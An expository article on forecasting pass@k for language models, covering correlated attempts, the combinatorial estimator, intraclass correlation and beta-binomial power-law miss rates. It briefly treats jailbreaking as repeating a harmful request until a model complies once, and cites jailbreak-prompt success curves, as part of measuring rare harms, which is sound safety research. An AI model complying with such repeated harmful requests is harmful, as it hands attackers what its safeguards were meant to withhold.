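# Correlated Samples and Overdispersion in Pass@k Forecasts for Language Models

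## What a pass@k forecast assumes

Pass@k measures how often a large language model solves a problem at least once in k tries. Researchers use it mostly where a computer can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests or math problems with known results. Safety researchers also use it for jailbreaking, where an attacker repeats a harmful request in the hope that the model complies once.

An attempt is one output of a model for one problem, which a verifier (a test suite, an answer key or a second model as judge) marks right or wrong. The success rate p of a problem is the probability that a single attempt at it succeeds. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and s is the average of p over them. Pass@k for the benchmark is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems.

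*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) took pass@k from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs and applied it to Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code. On HumanEval, the paper's set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) went up to 10,000 attempts per problem. With that many, the small model Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, up from 0.02% with one attempt.

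Measuring at this scale is expensive. Brown and colleagues paid $0.13 for each attempt by GPT-4o at an issue in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real software bugs, or $39 for one pass through it. Making 250 attempts per issue would cost $9,750, and 10,000 would cost $390,000. Measuring rare harms raises the same problem with a larger k, since a deployed model may receive the same kind of request from millions of users. Researchers therefore run a pilot of a few attempts per problem and use it to forecast the pass@k of a large run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000, made from pilots of roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem, against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem.

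### From one problem to a benchmark

For a single problem the forecast takes two lines. An attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k fail is the product of k such factors, (1 - p)^k, and the probability of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the formula gives nearly 1 for the easiest, 0.84 for the middle one and 0.05 for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, the hardest reaches 0.39 and the other two are nearly certain to be solved.

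The correct benchmark figure is the average of these curves over the problems. The plug-in binomial formula instead puts the benchmark's average success rate s in place of p and forecasts 1 - (1 - s)^k. This is attractive because a pilot run gives a fair estimate of s with little extra work. The formula is right only under four assumptions, which fail for different reasons.

The plug-in formula gives every problem the same success rate. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of three problems, one with success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt, the first set has the higher average pass rate, 53% to 13%. With twenty attempts, the true averages are 67% for the first set and 84% for the second, but the plug-in formula gives more than 99.9% and 94%, so it overestimates both and ranks them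 in the wrong order. Kazdan and colleagues instead let the success rate vary from problem to problem according to a beta distribution, which makes the counts of successes beta-binomial.

The forecast also assumes that each problem's success rate stays constant across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption and note that it rules out methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as repairing code after seeing the error message or adapting a jailbreak prompt to the last refusal. The rate can also change unintentionally if a provider changes how it serves the model partway through a run.

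The attempts must be independent given the pass rate p, meaning that once p is known, a failure on the first attempt doesn't change the probability of passing the second. Conditioning on the rate matters because people often mistake agreement between attempts for dependence. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems passed all five times or failed all five times. Independent attempts can produce this pattern if most rates lie near 0 or 1. A problem with p = 0.98, for example, has a 90% chance of passing all five times.

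Finally, a pass@k forecast assumes that the verifier is right, and often it isn't. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite have test suites that give inconsistent verdicts on the same candidate solution. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found a wrong answer key for the only problem in their subset that the larger Llama 3 model never "solved" in 10,000 attempts, so more attempts were unlikely to help. Formatting can also lead to wrong verdicts. In *More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026), the reference answer to one task was 12, and the scoring program marked "12th grade" wrong when it followed the usual answer marker and right when it stood alone.

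Accepting wrong answers inflates both the forecast and the measured pass@k. If a verifier wrongly accepts one attempt in a hundred at a problem the model cannot solve, independently each time, the problem has a 63% chance of appearing solved after 100 attempts. Having a judge model rate each attempt several times helps only a little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item on the VerifyBench benchmark carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

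### Why attempts at one fixed prompt are independent

Independence given the rate is the best justified of these assumptions, because under one common way of sampling it follows from how the software works.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Decoding settings then adjust these probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens them, and nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.95. The program draws one of the remaining tokens at random according to their probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats these steps until it reaches a stop signal. For Codex, the stop signals included the start of a new function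 or class.

The output of attempt j depends only on the prompt and settings (x) and the random numbers used in that attempt (U_j). If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, the mark is also a function of these two, Y_j = g(x, U_j), equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If x stays the same and each attempt uses fresh random numbers, the marks are independent and share one success rate p. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, and p is the sum of these products over all outputs the verifier accepts.

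This argument holds even if the attempts look alike. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one wrong answer, about nineteen attempts in twenty will repeat that answer, but the attempts are still independent. The repetition is already accounted for in p, which can be at most 0.05.

Brown and colleagues sampled in this way, using the same prompt and settings for every attempt, so that only random token choice varied the outputs. People who use a commercial model through its provider see only part of the sampling procedure, so they can't confirm that their samples are independent. Zhou and colleagues sent the five requests for each problem in one batch job and did not know in what order the provider processed them. They note that caching by the provider, or drift in how it serves the model, would violate the independence their analysis relies on. They had no way to detect either, and their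 check on the run labels could pick up only effects that differed between labels.

### The combinatorial estimator

For k no larger than the pilot run, there is a way to estimate pass@k without the binomial formula. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c successes, and estimated pass@k for k up to 100 by

1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Take a pilot of n = 10 attempts with c = 2 successes, and let k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain failures only. The estimate is 1 - 56/252 = 0.778.

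A more obvious approach would put the observed rate for this problem, 2/10, into the formula for one problem, which gives 1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672. If the true rate happens to be 0.2, this second number is exactly right and the combinatorial estimate looks too high. But the pilot does not always produce two successes, and an estimator has to be judged over all the counts that could have come up:

| Successes c in 10 attempts | Chance of this count if p = 0.2 | Combinatorial estimate of pass@5 | Estimate 1 - (1 - c/10)^5 |
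|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

On average, the combinatorial estimate equals the true value, while the observed-rate estimate is eight points too low. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the observed-rate method effectively drawing k attempts from the pilot with replacement, so the same attempt can be drawn twice. In their simulations, the gap had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. This underestimate arises within a single problem and is separate from the overestimate caused by giving all problems the same rate.

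The simplest method is to make k attempts and check whether any succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this method biased, but Chen and colleagues consider it unbiased and object only to its high variance. The combinatorial estimator also gives pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from one set of attempts.

An unbiased pass@k estimate can still be noisy. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Kazdan and colleagues give its variance as (1 - p)^n - (1 - p)^(2n), compared with p(1 - p)/n when k = 1. With n = 10 and p = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.31 for pass@10 and 0.13 for pass@1, so a benchmark needs many problems before the noise averages out.

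### Why the estimator tolerates correlation

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased by assuming that c follows a binomial distribution, which requires independent attempts, but a weaker assumption is enough. The ratio C(n - c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of k-sized subsets of the pilot attempts that contain no success. The estimator is therefore an average over these subsets, where each subset counts as 1 if it contains a success and 0 if not. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. So the estimator's expected value is the probability that a subset contains a success, averaged over the subsets.

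Suppose that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities do not depend on their order. Then, even without independence, every subset of size k has the same probability of containing a success, and this probability is pass@k for k attempts made in the same way. In the extreme case, a cache returns the same output for every attempt in a run, so c is either 0 or n and the estimate is either 0 or 1. On average the estimate equals p, which is the correct pass@k for a run that repeats a single output, whereas the binomial formula would give 1 - (1 - p)^k.

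*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated yes-or-no questions to one model. If the repetitions are exchangeable, the count of positive answers is the natural summary, and the analysis does not have to assume that answers are conditionally independent across prompts. If some prompts are known to be more reliable than others, the paper recommends keeping the separate answers instead of the count.

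Identical copies of one procedure should be exchangeable, and a diagnostic in *More Programs or More Rolls?* suggests that they are. It compared copies of the same model-calling program over three repeats, after removing the average effects of task and copy. The remaining pattern of scores in one repeat had a correlation of 0.006 with the pattern in the other two (95% interval -0.07 to 0.08). For different programs, the correlation was 0.789. Knowing which copy produced an answer therefore gave no lasting information, as exchangeability requires. The diagnostic does not show whether the copies' answers within one repeat were independent.

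The same tolerance makes the estimator useless for detecting correlation, since it uses only c from the data. When k is much smaller than n, its failure term is close to (1 - c/n)^k, whatever process produced the c successes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted results for 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreak prompts. They found that the probability of failing all k attempts on each one falls exponentially with k, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. If they computed the curves with this estimator, as Brown and colleagues did for the mathematics data, correlated attempts would have produced much the same curves.

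### Where the pilot run stops helping

When k exceeds n, C(n, k) is zero and the estimator is undefined. The Python evaluation-metrics library scorio returns an error in that case. (Its interval function uses 1 - (1 - p)^k, so its intervals are not valid for correlated attempts, although its point estimate is.) Kazdan and colleagues study the k > n case, where the budget allows fewer than k attempts per problem and a forecaster has to add a model of how success rates vary.

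The data cannot establish which statistical model is right. For example, one benchmark might have a success rate of 0.2 on every problem, while another has a rate of 0.4 on half its problems and 0 on the rest. A pilot with one attempt per problem would show about 20% successes on both, but pass@5 is 0.67 for the first and 0.46 for the second. More attempts per problem would distinguish these two benchmarks but still miss finer differences. Ten failures in a row are likely both for a problem with a success rate of 0.001 and for an impossible one, but pass@1000 is 0.63 for the former and 0 for the latter. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that a pilot cannot resolve success rates between zero and one divided by the number of attempts.

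A pass@k forecast can be wrong even for small k if the large run samples differently from the pilot. Suppose each pilot run picks one of two prompt wordings at random and uses it for all ten attempts, and a certain problem has a success rate of 0.4 under one wording and 0 under the other. Over many such pilots, the combinatorial estimate of pass@5 averages 0.46, which is correct for a large run that also keeps to one wording. If the large run instead picks a wording at random for every attempt, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, and pass@5 is 0.67. A single pilot's estimate is usually further off than the average because the pilot uses only one wording. It will be 0 or, typically, near 0.9.

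A forecast can therefore be wrong for several reasons. Problems differ in difficulty, which alone makes the plug-in binomial formula too optimistic. Attempts at the same prompt may turn out to be dependent when tested, even though the sampling procedure should make them independent. Some model or verifier errors persist however many attempts the model makes. All the attempts may share a prompt wording that suits the problem badly, and a low temperature or truncated sampling may make the correct answer unreachable. Reused seeds and caches can return an earlier attempt instead of a new one. The large run may also use a different sampling plan from the pilot, in which case even an accurate pilot estimates the wrong quantity.

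## How differences in problem difficulty distort the forecast

Differences in difficulty make the plug-in forecast too high even when every attempt is independent. Similarly, survey statisticians learn less about a country from five members of one household than from five strangers, because people who live together tend to resemble each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the statisticians' method to language models, treating each problem as a household and the attempts at it as members.

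### Why attempts at the same problem are correlated

Pick a problem at random from a benchmark and make two attempts at it. Let Y_1 and Y_2 be the marks, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Because the problem came from a random draw, its success rate p is a random quantity too, with average s. For any particular problem the two attempts are independent, so both succeed with probability p^2. Over all the problems that could have come up, the probability that both succeed is E[p^2], where E stands for the average over problems. The covariance of the two marks is this probability minus s^2, the value for two attempts at two separately chosen problems:

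Cov(Y_1, Y_2) = E[p^2] - s^2 = Var(p)

So the covariance of two attempts equals the variance of the success rates across the benchmark, which is zero if all problems have the same rate.

A single mark has variance s(1 - s). Dividing the covariance by this gives the intraclass correlation:

rho = Var(p) / (s(1 - s))

It runs from 0, when every problem has the rate s, to 1, when the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. Strictly speaking, this is rho_b, the part that comes from differences between problems. Independent attempts at one fixed prompt add nothing to it, and the next section covers whether that holds in practice.

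In the benchmark from the previous section, half the problems have a rate of 0.4 and the other half a rate of 0. The average is 0.2 and every rate lies 0.2 away from it, so Var(p) = 0.04. Dividing by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gives rho = 0.25. A first attempt at a random problem succeeds with probability 0.2. If it succeeds, a second attempt at the same problem succeeds with probability 0.4. The probability rises because the first success shows that the problem is from the solvable half, not because one attempt influences the other. Once the type of problem is known, the attempts are uncorrelated.

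The same reasoning gives the spread of success counts. Let c be the number of successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen problem. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all pairs. There are n variances of s(1 - s) and n(n - 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rho × s(1 - s), so

Var(c) = n s(1 - s) [1 + (n - 1) rho]

The variance of a binomial count with rate s is only the part before the bracket. The bracket is the design effect, and a value above 1 means overdispersion. On the example benchmark with ten attempts per problem, the binomial variance is 1.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, and the actual variance is 5.2. Half the problems yield no successes and the other half about four, whereas a binomial count would cluster around two. Bay and Yearick point out that the identity still holds when some pairs of attempts are more correlated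 than others. In that case, rho is the average correlation over all pairs.

### Why the plug-in formula is always too high

The miss rate is the probability that all k attempts fail. For the benchmark it is E[(1 - p)^k], but the plug-in formula uses (1 - s)^k. The formula averages before raising to the power k, which changes the result.

Plotted against p, the curve (1 - p)^k starts at 1, drops steeply and then flattens out. For k of 2 or more it is convex, which means that it never dips below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p = s gives

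(1 - p)^k ≥ (1 - s)^k - k(1 - s)^(k-1) (p - s)

Now average both sides over the problems. The average of p - s is zero, so the last term vanishes and leaves

E[(1 - p)^k] ≥ (1 - s)^k

The plug-in formula gives the true miss rate only when k = 1 or when all problems have the same success rate. Otherwise, by Jensen's inequality, the true miss rate is higher than the formula's value, and the true pass@k is lower.

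The plug-in formula overestimates pass@5 on the benchmark with rates of 0.4 and 0 because the hard problem raises the average miss rate more than the easy one lowers it. With five attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.2 has a miss rate of 0.328. Raising the success rate to 0.4 lowers the miss rate by 0.250, but lowering the success rate to 0 raises the miss rate by 0.672. Bay and Yearick add that pushing the rates further apart around the same average can only increase the overestimate.

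The plug-in forecast of pass@2 is too high by exactly Var(p), or rho × s(1 - s), because E[(1 - p)^2] = (1 - s)^2 + Var(p). For larger k, the error also depends on the averages of p^3 through p^k, which s and rho do not determine.

The proof assumes that the forecaster knows s. A pilot run gives only an estimate of s, and if that estimate is too low, the plug-in forecast can still fall below the true value. This happens most easily when the problems differ little in difficulty or k is small.

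### The beta-binomial and its slow miss rate

To say how far the true value lies below the plug-in forecast, one needs the whole distribution of success rates. The usual choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α-1) (1 - p)^(β-1) for rates between 0 and 1. If α and β are both above 1, most problems have middling rates. If both are below 1, the rates pile up near the two ends, as on a benchmark where the model finds most problems either easy or nearly hopeless. The mean is s = α/(α + β), and the variance is s(1 - s)/(α + β + 1). Dividing the variance by s(1 - s) leaves

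rho = 1/(α + β + 1)

Given s and rho, the two parameters are α = s(1 - rho)/rho and β = (1 - s)(1 - rho)/rho.

With success rates from this distribution, the counts of successes are beta-binomial. The miss rate is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. Written out, it is a product of k factors:

miss rate = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + k - 1)/(α + β + k - 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt fails when all the earlier ones have failed. The first factor is 1 - s. The plug-in formula uses this factor for all k attempts, but here the factors rise towards 1. After j failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance falls because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones, while the model's ability stays the same.

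When k is large the product is close to

miss rate ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(-α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is a power law, and it falls far more slowly than the exponential (1 - s)^k. At s = 0.27, an exponential miss rate halves with every 2.2 further attempts. A power law with α = 0.29 halves only when the number of attempts grows about elevenfold, so going from 1,000 attempts to 11,000 does as much as going from 100 to 1,100.

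Schaeffer and colleagues explain why pass@k curves look like power laws without relying on the beta distribution. Since the miss rate on any one problem falls exponentially, the power law has to come from the way success rates vary across problems. After k attempts, the problems most likely to remain unsolved are those with success rates below roughly 1/k, and the benchmark's miss rate follows the share of problems in that shrinking range. They prove that the miss rate falls as k^(-b) if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b-1). The converse also holds under mild regularity conditions. For a beta distribution, b is α. Their main evidence comes from the Pythia family of open models on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. The exponent implied by the spread of success rates there agreed closely with the exponent of the pass@k curve, although both came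 from the same attempts. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception that also fits the theory. Every jailbreak prompt worked on it within the sampling budget, so there were no prompts with extremely low success rates, and its miss rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why low success rates so often have the distribution that produces a power law. They suggest that benchmark designers want a range of difficulty and that researchers may prefer to write about curves with an interesting shape.

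### How much difficulty varies on two benchmarks

In a June 2026 preprint, Bay and Yearick measured rho_b on the logs that Brown and colleagues released. These logs cover 128 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, with 10,000 independent attempts at each problem by two sizes of Llama 3. With that many attempts, the share of successes on a problem is very close to its success rate, and random error adds at most 0.000025 to the variance. With a pilot of ten attempts, the addition would be large enough to need a correction. Bay and Yearick calculated the 95% intervals by resampling the problems with replacement 10,000 times. In the table below, the two pass@10 columns are calculated from s and rho_b with the formulas above, and the other figures are Bay and Yearick's.

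| Benchmark and model | s | rho_b | 95% interval | Plug-in pass@10 | Beta-binomial pass@10 | Measured pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

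All four correlations are large. In Brown and colleagues' breakdown for the 8B model on GSM8K, where the correlation is 0.47, the success rate is above 75% on 84 of the 128 problems, between 25% and 75% on 29, between 10% and 25% on 10, and below 10% on 5. The interval for the 70B model on GSM8K is the widest, probably because the model succeeds 93% of the time, so a few hard problems account for most of the variance.

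Some of this spread doesn't reflect real difficulty. The GSM8K problem with the wrong answer key is among the five hardest for the 8B model because the bad key lowers the measured success rate. The 70B model also fails this problem, which would make its pass@10,000 127/128, or 0.99, but Bay and Yearick report 1.00. This discrepancy is too small to matter for the correlations.

A large rho_b can produce a small forecasting error. The 8B model has almost the same rho_b on both benchmarks, but at k = 10 the plug-in formula exceeds the beta-binomial value by 4 points on GSM8K and by 37 points on MATH. On GSM8K the model solves nearly every problem within ten attempts, so the forecast cannot be much too high.

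### What an effective sample of two means

Bay and Yearick convert the design effect into an effective number of attempts, n_eff = n/(1 + (n - 1) rho). As n grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/rho. At rho = 0.48, two attempts per problem count as 1.35, ten count as 1.88, and 10,000 count as 2.08. The limit is between about 1.6 and 2.5 for the four pairs in the table, which is why Bay and Yearick write that 10,000 attempts at a problem are worth about two. The same formula explains why repeated ratings add little in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, where the intraclass correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93.

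For estimating the model's average success rate on the wider population of problems that the benchmark samples, 10,000 attempts at one problem are worth about as much as single attempts at two problems. With the 8B model on MATH, one attempt at each of 128 random problems estimates that average with a standard error of 3.9 points. Making 10,000 attempts at each problem, 1.28 million in all, lowers the standard error to 2.7 points, while one attempt at each of 256 problems would lower it to 2.8. The remaining 2.7 points come from the choice of problems, so more attempts at the same problems can't reduce them. Bay and Yearick therefore advise making about 1/rho_b attempts per problem and using the rest of the sampling budget on new problems.

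If only these 128 problems matter, the choice of problems is no longer a source of error, and 10,000 attempts at each give the average to within 0.03 points. The variance of the total number of successes from run to run is smaller than that of a binomial count with rate s by a factor of 1 - rho_b, because the average of p(1 - p) over the problems is s(1 - s)(1 - rho_b). The same differences in difficulty that produce overdispersion across randomly chosen problems therefore produce underdispersion in repeated runs of a fixed benchmark, so the binomial standard error is too large for the fixed benchmark and too small for the wider population.

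The effective sample size, n_eff, does not apply to pass@k either. On the same MATH problems, the 8B model's pass@k rose from 27% with one attempt to 98% with 10,000, which would be impossible if the later attempts added nothing. Bay and Yearick keep the two uses separate for this reason. Replacing k with n_eff in the plug-in formula to correct for correlation would be a mistake. At k = 10 it gives 1 - 0.73^1.88 = 0.45, while the beta-binomial value is 0.59, and the result never exceeds 0.48 however large k becomes.

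### A worked example and its limits

The 8B model on MATH is the clearest case for checking the beta-binomial against data, because Brown and colleagues report its pass@k at two large values of k. With s = 0.27 and rho = 0.48, the factor (1 - rho)/rho is 1.083, so α = 0.2925 and β = 0.791. Both are below 1, so the density of per-problem success rates is highest near 0 and 1.

The first four factors of the miss rate are 0.730, 0.860, 0.905 and 0.928. The product of the first ten is 0.411, so pass@10 is 0.59. The plug-in formula instead multiplies 0.73 by itself ten times, which gives a miss rate of 0.043 and a pass@10 of 0.96. Error in the pilot has little effect on this gap, since a pilot of one attempt at each of 128 problems would lower the average plug-in forecast by about half a percentage point.

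At k = 100, the plug-in formula gives a miss rate of about 2 in 100 trillion, so its pass@k forecast is effectively 1.00. The beta-binomial forecast of 0.79 is much closer to the 0.83 that Brown and colleagues measured, though it is too low, while the plug-in forecast is too high. At k = 10,000, the beta-binomial gives 0.94 and the measured value is 0.98. The plug-in forecast of 1.00 is nearer to the measurement there, but only because pass@k has almost reached its maximum.

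The beta distribution with the right mean and variance predicts that about 7 of the 128 problems would remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but only 2 did, for a measured pass@k of 98.44%. The choice of problems can't explain the gap, since s, rho and the measured pass@k all come from the same 128. Lowering rho to the bottom of its interval, 0.41, and keeping s at 0.27 raises the forecast to 0.97, which is still too low. The beta distribution has the wrong shape, because it gives about 8 of the 128 problems (6%) a success rate below one in 10,000, and the benchmark has fewer such problems. For the 70B model on MATH, the same calculation gives 0.97 against a measured 0.98, so the mismatch varies from model to model.

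Rho determines little about pass@k at large k, as two benchmarks with the same average show. On the first, half the problems have a rate of 0.4 and half have a rate of 0, as before. On the second, seven problems in eight have a rate of 0.1 and one in eight has a rate of 0.9.

| | s | rho | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
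| Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in formula | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The benchmark with the larger rho necessarily has the lower pass@2, but by k = 5 it has the higher pass@k. At k = 100 the benchmark with the smaller rho is stuck at 0.50 because half its problems have a success rate of exactly zero, a case covered in a later section. The plug-in formula is too high on both benchmarks, but by k = 100 its error is negligible on the one with the larger rho.

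A less artificial change to the MATH example has a similar effect. Suppose that 5% of the problems have a success rate of 0.01, which then drops to 0.0001. The average s falls by only 0.0005 and rho moves from 0.480 to 0.482, changes far too small to detect with 128 problems. But pass@1000 falls by 4.5 points, because the model would solve almost all of those problems within 1,000 attempts before the change and fewer than one in ten afterwards. Variance is insensitive to differences between rates near zero, since moving a rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes its distance from the mean.

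Kazdan and colleagues also argue that at large k, the forecast depends almost entirely on how success rates are distributed near zero. Knowing whether a problem's rate is 0.25 or 0.75 adds almost nothing. They fit the beta distribution by maximum likelihood, which responds to low rates much more than matching s and rho does, because the likelihood depends on the average of log p, and log p changes a great deal between 0.01 and 0.0001. But they note that the fitted forecast may not converge to the true pass@k even with unlimited attempts per problem, since the actual success rates may not follow a beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the highest success rate on the benchmark was as low as 0.01 or 0.1 for many models. They thought the standard beta was too rigid and added a third parameter for that maximum. Kazdan and colleagues tried this parameter and found that it did not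 improve their forecasts. The section on forecasting covers how well these fits work from a small pilot.

### Predicting the difficulty of each problem

One remedy is to predict a separate success rate for each problem from its text, rather than giving every problem the same rate. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) did this in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* for ten configurations of recent Qwen and Gemma models on MATH. Their model takes a numerical representation of the question and predicts the probability of a correct answer within a given number of tokens, so an attempt unfinished at the limit counts as a failure. They put each question's predicted rate into 1 - (1 - p)^k, averaged the results over 1,387 held-out questions, and compared the average with the combinatorial estimate from ten attempts per question.

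| Token limit | Measured pass@10 | Separate predicted rates | Beta-binomial around the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.004 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| 512 | 0.514 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| 4,096 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 0.939 |

Using separate rates did not eliminate the overestimate. Questions with the same predicted rate still have different true rates, so Jensen's inequality applies within each group as it does across the whole benchmark. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the true rate vary around the prediction according to a beta distribution, which brought the forecast closer to the measured pass@10 at every token limit they report.

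The same step also corrects the average prediction, which accounts for part of that improvement. At 128 tokens, the average predicted success rate for one attempt was at least about three times too high. Pass@10 can be at most ten times that average, so a pass@10 forecast of 0.098 implies an average of at least 0.0098, while the measured rate cannot exceed the measured pass@5 of 0.003. At the other token limits, the published averages are not enough to separate the effect of this correction from the effect of modeling the spread of difficulty. At 4,096 tokens, the beta-binomial forecast is about 2 points too low, which Jiang and colleagues trace partly to using one set of correction parameters for every token limit. Relaxing this constraint brought the forecast closer, but the more flexible version could predict that pass@k falls when a model has more tokens to work with.

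## Testing whether attempts at one prompt are independent

Attempts at one fixed prompt should be independent if each one uses fresh random numbers. The software could still behave differently from one batch of attempts to the next, so independence needs to be checked against data. The correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH can't show whether attempts are independent, because differences in difficulty between problems would produce them on their own. A test has to hold the problem fixed and measure the remaining correlation, rho_w.

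### Correlation as a hidden success rate

De Finetti's theorem describes this remaining correlation. If the attempts at a problem are exchangeable and the sequence could continue indefinitely, the marks behave exactly as if an unobserved success rate θ were first drawn at random and each attempt then succeeded independently with probability θ. Bay and Yearick apply this to language models by assuming that each session, a batch of attempts run together, has its own randomly drawn θ for a problem.

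Correlation within a problem is therefore the same thing as a success rate that changes between sessions. If θ varies around an average of p, the correlation between two attempts in one session is

rho_w = Var(θ) / (p(1 - p))

This is the formula for rho_b with sessions in place of problems. If a problem has a rate of 0.1 in half of its sessions and 0.3 in the other half, then p = 0.2, Var(θ) = 0.01 and rho_w = 0.0625. Because a variance can't be negative, rho_w can't be either.

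The condition that the sequence could continue without end is needed because some finite exchangeable sequences can't be explained by a hidden success rate. Suppose exactly one of two attempts always succeeds, and each is equally likely to be the one. The pair is exchangeable, but its correlation is -1, and a hidden rate can't produce a negative correlation. The pair can't be extended to a third attempt, because three attempts can't have exactly one success in every pair. Drawing without replacement from a short list of candidate outputs also produces negative correlation, because each wrong output drawn leaves fewer wrong ones for later.

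By the theorem, if the attempts within one session are exchangeable, their marks look like independent coin flips with rate θ, however large rho_w is. A session with 60 successes in 256 attempts gives a good estimate of θ for that session but no information about θ in the next one. A single session can show that the attempts are not exchangeable, for example if successes become rarer towards the end, but measuring rho_w takes at least two sessions on the same problem.

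### Two levels of correlation

On a benchmark, two attempts from the same session at the same problem share both a difficulty and a session. The shared difficulty contributes a covariance of Var(p), which is rho_b × s(1 - s). The shared session contributes rho_w × p(1 - p) on each problem, and the average of p(1 - p) over the problems is s(1 - s)(1 - rho_b). Adding the two contributions and dividing by s(1 - s) gives

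rho = rho_b + (1 - rho_b) rho_w

The derivation assumes that rho_w is the same on every problem. With rho_b = 0.4, even a rho_w of 0.05 raises the pooled correlation only from 0.40 to 0.43, so a pooled figure is weak evidence about rho_w.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly splits the variance of benchmark scores into a part from differences between questions and a part from the model answering the same question differently. The data include about 1,000 answers per question on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters s and 1 - s fits the accuracies of individual questions well. Because these parameters add up to 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.5, close to the values that Bay and Yearick measured. But Wang treats the answers to a question as independent. If all the answers to a question come from one session,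 the analysis counts any session effect as a difference between questions.

Repeated judgments by a model are similarly hard to interpret. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, calculated separately for correct and incorrect responses, so the difference between those groups does not inflate them. But some correct responses are easier to recognize than others, and that variation is enough to produce a high correlation even if every rating is an independent draw.

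### Estimating the correlation from counts

The usual estimator comes from the analysis of variance, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. Take J groups of n attempts each, N = nJ attempts in all, and let X_j be the number of successes in group j. John, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials*, give the formulas for right-or-wrong outcomes:

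MS_between = [Σ X_j²/n - (Σ X_j)²/N] / (J - 1)

MS_within = [Σ X_j - Σ X_j²/n] / (N - J)

estimated rho = (MS_between - MS_within) / (MS_between + (n - 1) MS_within)

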